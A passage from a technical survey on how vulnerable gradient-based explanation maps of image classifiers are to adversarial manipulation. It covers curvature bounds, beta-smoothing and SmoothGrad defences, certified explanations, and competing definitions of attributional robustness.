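A network can have a large Hessian, however, and still have flat surfaces of equal output. Ghorbani and colleagues take a single neuron, $f(x)=q(w^\top x)$ with a non-linear $q$, as the simplest model whose explanation an attacker can change. Its gradient is $q'(w^\top x)\,w$, so a perturbation multiplies every feature's score by the same factor. The gradient stays along $w$, and the surfaces of equal output are flat. Ghorbani and colleagues rescale their maps to sum to one, which cancels this factor, so the neuron's map does not change. A network needs at least two neurons with different weights for a perturbation to turn its map.

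### An example with two features

Consider the score

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

at the points $(1,\,-0.01)$ and $(0.99,\,0.01)$. The first point scores 1 + 0 and the second 0.99 + 0.01, so the output is 1 at both. The points are $\sqrt{0.01^2+0.02^2}\approx0.022$ apart. At the first point the second neuron is off and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map gives all the importance to the first feature. At the second point both neurons are on and the gradient is (1, 1), so the features are equally important. The explanation has turned by 45 degrees.

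The contour line runs straight up from $(1,\,-0.01)$ to $(1,\,0)$, where it bends, and then continues diagonally to $(0.99,\,0.01)$. The explanation changes direction only at this bend. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrated this idea in 2017 with a drawing in which a small step past a bend turns the gradient from horizontal to vertical.

Softplus rounds off the bend. The derivative of $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)$ is $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which rises gradually from 0 to 1, so the second feature also gains importance gradually.

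| Activation | Gradient at the first point | Gradient at the second point | Turn | Largest curvature on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 45° | infinite at the bend |
| Softplus, $\beta=100$ | (1.00, 0.27) | (1.00, 0.73) | 21° | 19 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | (1.00, 0.48) | (1.00, 0.52) | 2.3° | 1.8 |
| Softplus, $\beta=1$ | (0.731, 0.498) | (0.729, 0.503) | 0.3° | 0.26 |

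At $\beta=1$, the scores of the two points differ slightly (2.001 and 2.004), so they no longer lie on exactly the same contour line. For the larger values of $\beta$, the scores agree to at least six decimal places.

### The curvature theorem

Dombrowski and colleagues proved in 2019 that curvature limits how far the normalised gradient can move. For two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface of equal output,

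$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\ \le\ |\lambda_{\max}|\;d_g(p,p_0)\ \le\ \beta\,C\;d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere on the relevant piece of surface. The distance $d_g$ is the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest route along the surface. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem has three assumptions:

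- The network uses softplus with parameter $\beta$.
- Both points lie in a small ball around $p$, and the part of the surface inside this ball is connected.
- The gradient's length is at least some $c>0$ on this part of the surface.

The third assumption is needed because the normal is the gradient divided by its length. Where the gradient is nearly zero, even a slight change can reverse its direction.

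The proof first shows that the Hessian's norm is at most $\beta\tilde C$, where the constant $\tilde C$ is made up of products of the layers' weight norms. The gradient's length is at least $c$, so dividing by it bounds the principal curvatures, $|\lambda_{\max}|\le\beta\tilde C/c$, which gives $C=\tilde C/c$. The proof then adds up the turns of the normal along the shortest route from $p_0$ to $p$. The normal turns at a rate of at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$, so the total is at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ times the length of the route.

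In the two-feature example with $\beta=100$, the normal changes by 0.37. The largest curvature is about 19 and the route is about 0.0225 long, so the first inequality limits the change to 0.43, which is close to the true value. The second inequality, which contains $\beta$, gives a limit of about 6. Two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so this limit has no effect at $\beta=100$, even with only two neurons. It does shrink in proportion to $\beta$ as long as the weights and $c$ stay fixed, and this is the basis for the smoothing that Dombrowski and colleagues propose as a remedy.

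They also point out that the route along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line. Two images may be nearly identical pixel by pixel and still be far apart along the surface, which gives the normal more room to turn. A successful attack could therefore result from a sharp bend or a long route, and the theorem does not distinguish between them.

### The Hessian along a path

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* removes this ambiguity with a more general derivation, which also allows the output to change. Take any path $\gamma$ from the original input $x$ to the manipulated input $\tilde x$, whether or not it stays on the surface. The gradient at the end equals the gradient at the start plus all the changes on the way:

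$$\nabla f(\tilde x)-\nabla f(x)=\int_0^1 H(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)\,dt$$

Suppose the Hessian's norm never exceeds $H^*$. The norm here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Then

$$\|\nabla f(\tilde x)-\nabla f(x)\|\ \le\ H^*\int_0^1\|\dot\gamma(t)\|\,dt\ =\ H^*\,L(\gamma),$$

where $L(\gamma)$ is the length of the path. The shortest path is the straight line, whose length is simply $\|\tilde x-x\|$. If the gradient changes a great deal between two nearby inputs, the Hessian must therefore be large somewhere on the straight line between them, however long the route along the surface may be. This bound applies to the gradient itself, so it also counts changes in length that leave the normalised map as it was.

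Ghorbani and colleagues had used the local version of this argument, in which a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by approximately $H\delta$. They attributed fragile explanations to high input dimension as well as non-linearity. Dimension matters in the path bound because changing each of $d$ values by $\epsilon$ produces a perturbation of length $\epsilon\sqrt d$. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a change of 8/255, this length is about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and about 12, seven times as long, for a 224 by 224 colour image. Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 explanations harder to disturb than ImageNet ones, but they used different networks for the two datasets, so dimension may not be the only reason.

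The Hessian in turn depends on the weights. For a fully connected network with $L$ layers, let $\|W^{(l)}\|$ be the Frobenius norm of layer $l$'s weights, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the largest absolute values of the activation function's first and second derivatives. Then

$$\|H\|\ \le\ s_2\sum_{m=1}^{L}s_1^{\,L+m-2}\ \prod_{l=1}^{m}\|W^{(l)}\|^2\prod_{l=m+1}^{L}\|W^{(l)}\|$$

Each term of the sum covers the bends in one layer $m$. A change in the input passes through layers 1 to $m$ before it moves a neuron in that layer along its bend. The effect on the gradient then passes through every layer from the output back to the input. The weights up to layer $m$ therefore appear twice in the term, and the later weights appear once.

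For softplus, $s_1=1$ and $s_2=\beta/4$. The 2019 proof used $\beta$ instead of $\beta/4$, so the later proof's constant is four times smaller. The resulting bound is still loose, because it assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as its norm permits. In the two-feature example with $\beta=100$, the gradient changes by 0.46. The upper bound on this change is 0.56 using the largest Hessian on the straight line, 0.79 using the largest Hessian anywhere, and 1.58 using the weights. No two gradients of this network differ by more than 1.41, so the last bound gives no information. For a deep network, the bound based on the weights multiplies many more such norms.

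The formula also shows that how strongly a network bends depends on its weights as well as $\beta$. A softplus network with $\beta=10$ has exactly the same outputs and gradients as one with $\beta=1$ whose first-layer weights are ten times larger and whose last-layer weights are ten times smaller, once the biases are adjusted to match. Training could therefore cancel the effect of a smaller $\beta$ by choosing different weights. According to *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, this does not happen in practice, because networks trained with different $\beta$ have similar weight norms.

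### Networks with exact ReLUs

The curvature theorem gives no finite bound for the ReLU networks that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked, because the bound $\beta C\,d_g$ grows without limit as softplus approaches the ReLU. The surface of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, so the curvature is zero on each piece and infinite at the kinks.

The later paper extends the path argument to this case. It treats the second derivative of the ReLU as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1. The Hessian then has no ordinary value at a kink, but it can still be integrated along a path. In the two-feature example, the path crosses one spike, at $x_2=0$, which adds (0, 1) to the gradient and accounts for its full change from (1, 0) to (1, 1). In the paper's own example, the path crosses two kinks and the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

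For a general fully connected ReLU network and a path of constant output that crosses $K$ kinks, the paper states the bound

$$\|\nabla f(\tilde x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2\ \le\ K\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W^{(l)}\|^2$$

The gradient stays the same along any path within one flat piece, however long, but even a very short path can turn it by crossing a kink.

This bound is weaker than it looks. The gradient of a ReLU network is never longer than the product of the weight norms, so two gradients can differ by at most twice that product. Squaring this limit gives four times the squared product, which is the formula's value at $K=4$. The formula is therefore looser than this simple limit when a path crosses more than four kinks, and a path through a large image network is likely to cross many more. The formula does show that smaller weights reduce the largest possible change in a ReLU network, but so does the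 simple limit.

### Measured curvature

Whether real networks follow these bounds is an empirical question. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, tested this with networks that they had trained to bend less. They object to the plain Hessian norm as a measure because it depends on scale. Doubling a function doubles its Hessian, although the surfaces of equal output stay exactly where they were. They therefore divide the Hessian norm by the gradient norm:

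$$\mathcal C_f(x)=\frac{\|H(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The norm in the numerator is the spectral norm, the most by which the Hessian can stretch any vector, and it never exceeds the Frobenius norm. Apart from $\varepsilon$, this ratio is at least as large as every principal curvature, because it covers all directions, including those that leave the surface. Srinivas and colleagues prove a bound on the relative change of the gradient that, for small perturbations, is approximately

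$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}\ \lesssim\ \|\delta\|\;\mathcal C_f(x)$$

They measured the ratio for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, using the loss as $f$. The standard network used softplus with $\beta=1000$ in place of the ReLU and had an average ratio of 271. Their flattest network had an average ratio of 25 and almost the same accuracy (77.3% against 77.4%). When they added random noise to the images, the gradients of the low-curvature networks changed about a tenth as much as those of the standard network, and the changes followed the trend of the bound.

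The measurements in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* fit this account and support the objection to the plain Hessian norm. The Berlin group trained small networks on CIFAR-10, added Gaussian noise to the test images and calculated the correlation between the gradient maps of the original and noisy images.

| Training | Hessian norm | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=10$, no weight decay | 504 | 0.34 |
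| $\beta=5$, no weight decay | 281 | 0.39 |
| $\beta=1$, no weight decay | 59 | 0.61 |
| $\beta=0.5$, no weight decay | 39 | 0.67 |
| $\beta=10$, strong weight decay | 9.5 | 0.64 |

In the first four rows, the maps become steadier as the Hessian norm shrinks. The network in the last row, which was trained with a penalty on large weights, has a Hessian norm four times smaller than that of the network above it, but its maps are slightly less steady. Small weights also shorten the gradient, so part of the drop in the Hessian norm is probably a change of scale that does not make the maps steadier.

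Both experiments used random noise, whereas an attacker searches for the worst direction. The bounds are also too loose to constrain an attacker much at realistic perturbation sizes. With an average ratio of 271, the approximate bound falls below 100% only for perturbations shorter than about 0.004, and with a ratio of 25, only for those shorter than 0.04. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a CIFAR image by a single brightness step gives a perturbation of length 0.22. The trend of the bound is therefore better supported than its absolute level, and the bound cannot certify that a map is safe from a real attack.

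### From a sensitive map to a chosen one

The theorems are upper bounds on how much a gradient map can change. They prove that a large change over a short distance requires a large Hessian somewhere along the way, but not that a large Hessian makes an attack succeed or that the most strongly curved network is the easiest to attack.

An attacker also may not be able to turn a sensitive map into a chosen target. The two-feature ReLU network has an infinitely sharp bend, but away from the kinks its gradient can only be (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), so no input gives the first feature twice the importance of the second. If the network had a third feature that it ignored, no perturbation could make that feature appear important. The largest principal curvature measures how fast the normal can turn in one direction. To reach an arbitrary target, an attacker has to turn the normal in many directions,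 so many principal curvatures must be large enough. The curvature theorem uses only the largest, so the evidence that attackers can reach chosen targets comes from the attack experiments.

An attacker must also be able to change the map without changing the prediction. For a single neuron this is impossible, because the direction that changes the gradient fastest also changes the score fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues show that the two directions differ in a two-layer network. They also measured the angle between them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the two can be perpendicular. The most effective direction for changing the map may therefore lie along a surface where the score stays constant.

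How easily a perturbation reorders features depends on the gaps between their scores as well as on curvature. If one feature leads another by a gap $\Delta$, the map must move by at least $\Delta/\sqrt2$ before the two swap ranks. Two networks with the same curvature can therefore differ in how easily an attacker pushes a feature out of the top ten. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) proposes a defence that widens these gaps directly, without regard to curvature.

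### Beyond the gradient

Dombrowski and colleagues proved their theorem for the gradient but attacked six methods. For gradient × input, the extension is simple. The difference between the two maps splits into two parts:

$$\tilde x\odot\nabla f(\tilde x)-x\odot\nabla f(x)=\tilde x\odot\big(\nabla f(\tilde x)-\nabla f(x)\big)+(\tilde x-x)\odot\nabla f(x)$$

The path bound limits the first part, and the second part is small when the perturbation and the gradient are small. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a line, so similar reasoning applies to every point on that line.

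LRP is different because its map is not the normal of the surface. As Sundararajan and colleagues objected, two networks with identical outputs can have different LRP maps. Because these networks have the same surface, with the same curvature everywhere, the surface's shape cannot determine the LRP map. A theorem about LRP would have to account for how the network computes its output. Dombrowski and colleagues left such a theorem to future work, but they expected similar results because smoothing also helped in their LRP experiments.

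LRP also shows that stability under random noise is a poor guide to whether explanations can be manipulated, because random noise rarely moves an input in the particular directions that an attacker looks for. In the CIFAR-10 tests of *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, the LRP maps before and after adding the highest level of noise had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.32 for the gradient maps of the same network. Dombrowski and colleagues still forged LRP maps on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, though with a different network.

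The curvature account is also limited for transformers. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, and its attention weights determine how much each patch draws on the others. Some users read these weights as an explanation map. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that the robustness of such maps depends on entropy, which is high when attention is spread evenly over the patches. The usual softmax step makes the weights sum to one. If the weights must also stay nearly even, an attacker can change them only slightly, but if they can concentrate on a few patches, the map can change completely.

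Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a transformer, ViT-B/16, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and searched for the perturbation that changed each map most. They measured the change on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite direction). Training with a higher learning rate, which according to their theory lowers curvature, reduced the average worst-case change of the gradient map from 0.11 to 0.07. For attention rollout, a map that combines the attention weights of all layers, the same training raised the average worst-case change from 0.12 to 0.35.

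## Smoothing the explanation

The curvature bound shrinks in proportion to the softplus parameter $\beta$, so Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing explanations with a small $\beta$. Unlike defences that retrain the network to reduce its curvature, this one changes only how the user computes the map.

### Beta-smoothing

Beta-smoothing uses the original ReLU network for every prediction. To explain a prediction, the user copies the network, keeps the same weights, replaces each ReLU in the copy with softplus, and runs the explanation method on the copy. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well.

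The Berlin attack uses the same substitution, but with a $\beta$ large enough that the copy's maps match those of the real network. The defender chooses a $\beta$ small enough that the maps differ. At zero, where the gap between softplus and ReLU is largest, softplus with $\beta=1$ returns 0.69 instead of 0. A neuron whose summed input is −1 has a slope of 0 in the ReLU network but 0.27 in a copy with $\beta=1$, so the features that feed it receive some credit.

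To test the method, Dombrowski and colleagues took images they had already manipulated and gradually lowered $\beta$. The explanation map became less correlated with the attacker's target and more correlated with the original map, and the original explanation reappeared. This worked for all six of their explanation methods.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, had already proposed another way to smooth a map. They add random noise to the image many times, compute a map for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

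$$h_{\mathrm{SG}}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(x+\epsilon_i),\qquad \epsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad to produce cleaner pictures and did not consider attackers. In their experiments, the best maps came from noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference. Dombrowski and colleagues found that SmoothGrad also undoes manipulation, since raising $\sigma$ brings back the original map, much as lowering $\beta$ does.

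Beta-smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the image, typically 10 to 50. But SmoothGrad is more general. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that averaging over perturbations works with every explanation method and type of model, including models that have no ReLU to replace. The noise can also take other forms, as in NoiseGrad, which perturbs the network's weights instead of the image.

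### The theorem that links them

For a single neuron, the two methods are nearly the same. Let $g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)$ and $g_\beta(x)=\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(w^\top x)$. Dombrowski and colleagues state that

$$\mathbb E_{\epsilon\sim p_\beta}\big[\nabla g(x-\epsilon)\big]=\nabla g_{\beta/\|w\|}(x),\qquad p_\beta(\epsilon)=\frac{\beta}{\big(e^{\beta\epsilon/2}+e^{-\beta\epsilon/2}\big)^2}$$

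The left-hand side is SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies, and the right-hand side is beta-smoothing.

The proof starts with a single number $z$. The slope of the ReLU is 0 below zero and 1 above it, so if noise $\epsilon$ shifts $z$ to $z-\epsilon$, the average slope is the probability that $\epsilon<z$. The slope of softplus, $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, equals this probability when the noise has the density $p_\beta$. Softplus is thus the ReLU averaged over that noise. For a neuron with weights $w$, only the noise along $w$ matters, and the neuron multiplies it by $\|w\|$, which turns $\beta$ into $\beta/\|w\|$.

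The proof has a small gap. It draws the noise for each feature independently from $p_\beta$ and assumes that the noise along $w$ has the same distribution. This holds if $w$ picks out a single feature. Otherwise, the noise along $w$ is a weighted sum of several draws, with the same variance but a slightly different shape, so the equality is only approximate. The practical difference is small, because $p_\beta$ resembles a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $1.7/\beta$.

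In the two-feature example from the previous section, each neuron has one feature as its input, so the theorem holds exactly. With $\beta=10$, the noise turns the second neuron on in 48% of the copies of the first point and 52% of the copies of the second. SmoothGrad therefore returns the maps (1.00, 0.48) and (1.00, 0.52), which are the same as the softplus network's maps.

The theorem does not extend to deep networks. SmoothGrad adds noise at the input, which reaches all later neurons in altered form, whereas beta-smoothing smooths each neuron separately. For deep networks, Dombrowski and colleagues observed only that both methods give visually similar maps with much less noise than the plain gradient.

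### Attacks on the smoothed map

Recovering the original map from a manipulated image shows only that smoothing works against an attacker who did not expect it. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore also attacked the smoothed maps directly. They ran 100 targeted attacks for each comparison and used $\beta=0.8$ for beta-smoothing. In most cases, the forged maps were less similar to their targets than without smoothing, by all three similarity measures, and the images were changed as much or more. SmoothGrad and beta-smoothing resisted the attacks about equally well.

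Smoothing thus makes forgeries worse but does not prevent them. The results do not show how many forgeries would still deceive someone, because no threshold for success was set. The comparison may also favour beta-smoothing slightly. For five of the six explanation methods, the attack on the smoothed map ran for at most 500 steps, while most attacks on unsmoothed maps ran for 1,500. The attacks on SmoothGrad ran for 1,500 steps and had similar results, so the shorter search is probably not the main reason the forgeries were worse.

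Two other evaluations had mixed results. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and Mardziel, 2020) reports that a random smoothing technique, which requires no retraining, consistently made maps more robust on a range of image models. *On Smoothed Explanations* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) found that smoothed explanations resist mainly additive attacks, which add a small amount to each pixel value. An attacker who combined additive and non-additive changes could still manipulate them.

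### Does a smoothed map still explain the model?

The main objection to smoothing is that the map describes a different function from the one that made the decision. For SmoothGrad, Sarpong and Commey make this precise. The average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model,

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E_\epsilon\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

If the user takes absolute values before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Beta-smoothing also doesn't directly explain the model that makes the decisions, because it computes the explanation from a softplus copy. A rejected loan applicant would learn which inputs affected the copy's output rather than the output of the model used to reject her.

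Robustness alone does not make an explanation useful. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the slope of every neuron in a fully connected network approaches a constant that does not depend on the input (½ in the first layer), so the gradient map becomes the same for every input. No change to the input could manipulate this map, but it would also contain no information about the individual prediction.

Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that the fine detail that smoothing removes may be largely meaningless. They moved an image a tiny distance in a random direction, too little for a person to notice, and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The gradient fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every image along the path correctly. They argue that a local average of the gradient is more meaningful than its value at any one point. They concede that the noisy map could be accurate if the network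 relies on scattered pixels.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) constructs a function that SmoothGrad explains better than the gradient does. The output $f(a,b)$ stays within ½ of the average $(a+b)/2$, but the function is made of small pieces that each depend on only one feature. At the point (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so $b$ appears irrelevant. Yet raising $b$ by 4, to 15.9, raises the output to 18. SmoothGrad with very wide noise gives approximately (½, ½), which correctly predicts this increase of 2.

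The raw gradient in this example still describes very small changes correctly, so which map is more faithful depends on the size of the change the user wants to understand. The example also assumes that the fine detail cancels out over larger distances, which may not be true of a real network.

### Tests of the objection

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tested whether the grain in gradient maps comes from the network itself. They trained networks that differed only in the $\beta$ of their activation function, on four image datasets with ten random starts each. The closer the activation was to a ReLU, the more fine detail the gradient maps contained on average. They conclude that the grain reflects sharp changes in the function the network has learned, and that SmoothGrad acts as a low-pass filter, removing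 fine detail and keeping coarse structure.

To measure how much an explanation method departs from the original network, they define an "explanation gap", the squared difference between the gradients of the original function and the smoothed one, summed over the data. The smoothed function is usually not available, so they instead compare the average spatial frequency of the smoothed map with that of the plain gradient. This frequency is higher for maps with finer detail. The table shows their results for SmoothGrad, averaged over 1,000 images.

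| Network | Frequency, gradient | Frequency, SmoothGrad | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network | 0.390 | 0.286 | 27% |
| Same design, trained with softplus ($\beta=0.9$) | 0.202 | 0.196 | 3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 6% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.222 | 0.221 | under 1% |

The objection is therefore strongest for the small ReLU network, where SmoothGrad removes much of what the gradient contained. The network trained with softplus has smoother maps even without SmoothGrad, so its user can have a smooth map that still describes the network in use.

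However, a small drop does not prove that a map is faithful. As Mehrpanah and colleagues note, the measure does not depend on position, so moving the highlighted region to the wrong part of the image would not change the score. A large drop could also occur when the lost detail did not matter to the decision. The zigzag function, for example, has real fine detail, but its raw gradient is still a poor guide to larger changes.

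Other tests do not settle the dispute either:

- *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, on explanation maps. SmoothGrad made the maps easier to learn for all three gradient-based methods tested. This is evidence that smoothed maps are more regular, but a regular map can still be wrong.
- *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that SmoothGrad adds noise of its own, because it pushes some pixels outside the valid range. If a pixel is already fully white, for instance, half of the noisy copies make it brighter than white. The network never saw such values in training.
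- Ajalloeian and colleagues found settings in which smoothed maps were better than plain gradient maps and others in which they were worse.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad to reduce the noise in its maps but calls it uncertain whether that noise encodes real features of the model. The evidence best supports the view that the noise is part of the function the network computes, at least for ReLU networks, but how important it is for the network's decisions remains unknown.

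### Averaging several explanation methods

A user can average the maps from several methods on the same image, instead of averaging one method's maps over many noisy images. Baniecki and Biecek's survey lists this approach under the title *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020). The defense relies on attacks against one method having limited effect on the others. If an attack shifts only one of six maps, the average moves by a sixth of that shift.

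According to Noppel and Wressnegger, attacks carry over to some extent between methods of the same family, so the methods should come from different families. Wang and colleagues found that the smoothness of the network's decision surface affects how well attacks transfer, so the protection depends partly on the network. An attacker can also target all the methods at once.

Averaging also makes the map harder to interpret. For the lender's model, the gradient is (2, −1.5, 0.5) and gradient × input is (6, −3, 0.5). Their average, (4, −2.25, 0.5), measures neither the model's sensitivity to each feature nor each feature's contribution to the score.

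### Certificates for smoothed maps

The defences so far have no guarantee against a better attack. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, prove a guarantee for a variant of SmoothGrad called Sparsified SmoothGrad. For each noisy copy of the image, this method sets the largest entries of the gradient map to 1 and the rest to 0. The average $\bar h_i$ is the share of noisy copies in which entry $i$ is among the largest.

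A perturbation of length at most $\rho$ can change these shares only to a limited extent. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Levine and colleagues prove that $\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i)$ changes by at most $\rho/\sigma$. In the worst case, one entry falls by this amount while another rises by it, so entry $i$ certainly stays ahead of entry $j$ if

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big)\ \ge\ \bar h_j$$

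With $\rho=0.03$ and $\sigma=0.3$, for example, an entry with a 70% share stays ahead of every entry with a share of 62% or less.

From this they derive a guarantee that at least $i$ of the top $K$ entries of the map stay in the top $K$ if the inequality holds between the $i$-th largest and the $(2K-i)$-th largest entry. To certify that at least 60 of the top 100 stay, one checks the inequality between the 60th and the 140th entry. If fewer than 60 stayed, at least 41 new entries would have to enter the top 100. At least one of them would come from below rank 140 and would have to overtake one of the first 60, which the inequality rules out.

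The guarantee covers every perturbation up to the chosen length, whatever method the attacker uses. It holds with a set probability, such as 95%, because the user can only estimate the shares from a finite number of noisy copies. With 50 copies of an ImageNet picture, the margin of error for each share is 0.395, which is too large for a useful guarantee. Levine and colleagues therefore use 8,192 copies, which reduces the margin to 0.031. Even then, they get no satisfactory guarantee for ordinary SmoothGrad with its maps rescaled to fit the theorem.

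Their main ImageNet results use a radius of $\rho=0.03$, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and take the top 20% of entries as $K$. This radius is very small. An attacker who changes only one colour value can change it by about 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by one step gives a perturbation of length 1.5, fifty times the certified radius.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels and can do so for any explanation method. A pixel counts as important if it belongs to the top $K$ per cent in more than 75% of the noisy copies, and as unimportant if it falls outside the top $K$ per cent in more than 75%. All other pixels receive no certificate. With $\sigma=0.15$, each certified label holds within a radius of

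$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\approx0.10$$

The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and uses 100 noisy copies of each image. It covers only the pixel's label in the smoothed map, not its exact score or the unsmoothed map.

Anani and colleagues applied this to twelve explanation methods and five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. On ResNet-18, the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation received almost no certificates when computed for the input pixels. LRP and RISE, a black-box method that covers random parts of the image, did best. Deleting the pixels certified as important also caused the steepest initial drop in the network's confidence for these two methods, which suggests that their certified pixels matter to the prediction.

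The results also show that a map can be robust without explaining the prediction. When the gradient and guided backpropagation were computed at the network's last spatial layer instead of the input, most of their pixels were certified, because both methods produced almost the same grid-like pattern under all noise. Anani and colleagues then combined four images of different classes into one picture and checked whether the certified pixels lay in the image of the class being explained. For these two methods, the certified pixels lay in the correct image no more often than chance.

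## What a robust explanation is, and training models to have one

Levine and colleagues certify how many of a map's most important entries remain top-ranked, while Anani and colleagues certify the label of each pixel. Both are guarantees of robustness, so a user can't tell from that word alone what is safe. Noppel and Wressnegger compared the definitions in use and found that they all specify which pairs of inputs to compare and how closely the two explanation maps must agree.

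### Twelve definitions

A definition of robustness can compare all pairs of inputs, or only pairs that are nearby ($\|x-\tilde x\|\le\epsilon$), in the same predicted class, or both. Comparing only within a class makes sense because the maps for "cat" and "dog" explain different predictions, so they may differ even if the pictures are almost identical.

For every pair in the comparison, one of three conditions must hold:

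- **Equality:** the maps are the same, $h(x)=h(\tilde x)$.
- **Similarity:** the maps differ by at most a fixed tolerance, $d(h(x),h(\tilde x))\le\tau$.
- **Proportionality,** which mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity: the maps differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs, $d(h(x),h(\tilde x))\le K\|x-\tilde x\|$.

None of the three conditions depends on scale, so a map and the same map with every value doubled count as equal. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, adds that this rarely matters in practice, because explanation values usually range from 0 to 1.

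Four choices of pairs and three conditions make twelve definitions. The table shows where earlier work fits in.

| Pairs compared | Equality | Similarity | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | too strict | too strict | Wang and colleagues |
| Same class | too strict | – | – |
| Nearby | gradient maps inside one flat piece of a ReLU network | Levine and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
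| Nearby and same class | – | Dombrowski and colleagues | – |

Noppel and Wressnegger consider three of the definitions too strict to be useful. Equality for all inputs allows only one map, similarity for all inputs allows only slight variations on one map, and equality within a class allows one map per class.

Requiring equal maps for every pair of nearby inputs is equivalent to requiring them for all inputs if the input space has no gaps, as with real-valued pixels. One can then go from any input to any other in steps shorter than $\epsilon$, and no step may change the map. Equality is therefore useful only around a particular input. For the gradient method, it holds within the linear region of a ReLU network that contains the input. A user can estimate the largest ball around the input that fits in this region, and no perturbation inside that ball can change the gradient.

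Proportionality implies similarity. If two maps differ by at most $K$ times the distance between their inputs, then maps of inputs within a radius $\epsilon$ differ by at most $K\epsilon$, so similarity holds for any tolerance $\tau\ge K\epsilon$. The 2024 paper prints this inequality backwards by mistake, and Noppel corrects it. The converse is false because similarity permits a sudden jump of up to $\tau$.

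A guarantee around each input also does not imply a guarantee with one radius for all inputs. For example, the curvature theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues assumes a ball in which the surface of equal output is connected. Noppel points out that a radius that meets this condition at one input can fail to meet it at another.

### One phrase for two properties

Wang and colleagues use "attributional robustness" to mean proportionality. According to Noppel and Wressnegger, two other groups use the same term to mean similarity between nearby inputs of the same class. Two small models show how much these properties differ.

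The model $f(x)=x_1+0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ has the gradient map (1, 0) where $x_2$ is negative and (1, 0.1) where it is positive. No two maps differ by more than 0.1, so the model satisfies similarity with $\tau=0.1$. But it violates proportionality for every $K$, because two inputs on opposite sides of $x_2=0$ can be arbitrarily close while their maps still differ by 0.1.

The model $g(x)=x_1+\mathrm{softplus}_{10}(x_2)$ has no kink, and its second derivative is at most 10/4, so it satisfies proportionality with $K=2.5$. But its map changes from (1, 0.007) to (1, 0.993) between the inputs (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5), so it violates similarity with $\tau=0.1$ by a wide margin for inputs up to a distance of 1 apart. A paper could truthfully report attributional robustness for either model, but in a sense that is false of the other.

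### Robustness against which adversary

The right definition of a robust explanation depends on the attack. For a prediction-preserving attack, the definition need only cover pairs of inputs with the same class. A dual attack changes the class as well, so this restriction would exclude the pairs of original and attacked inputs that the definition needs to cover.

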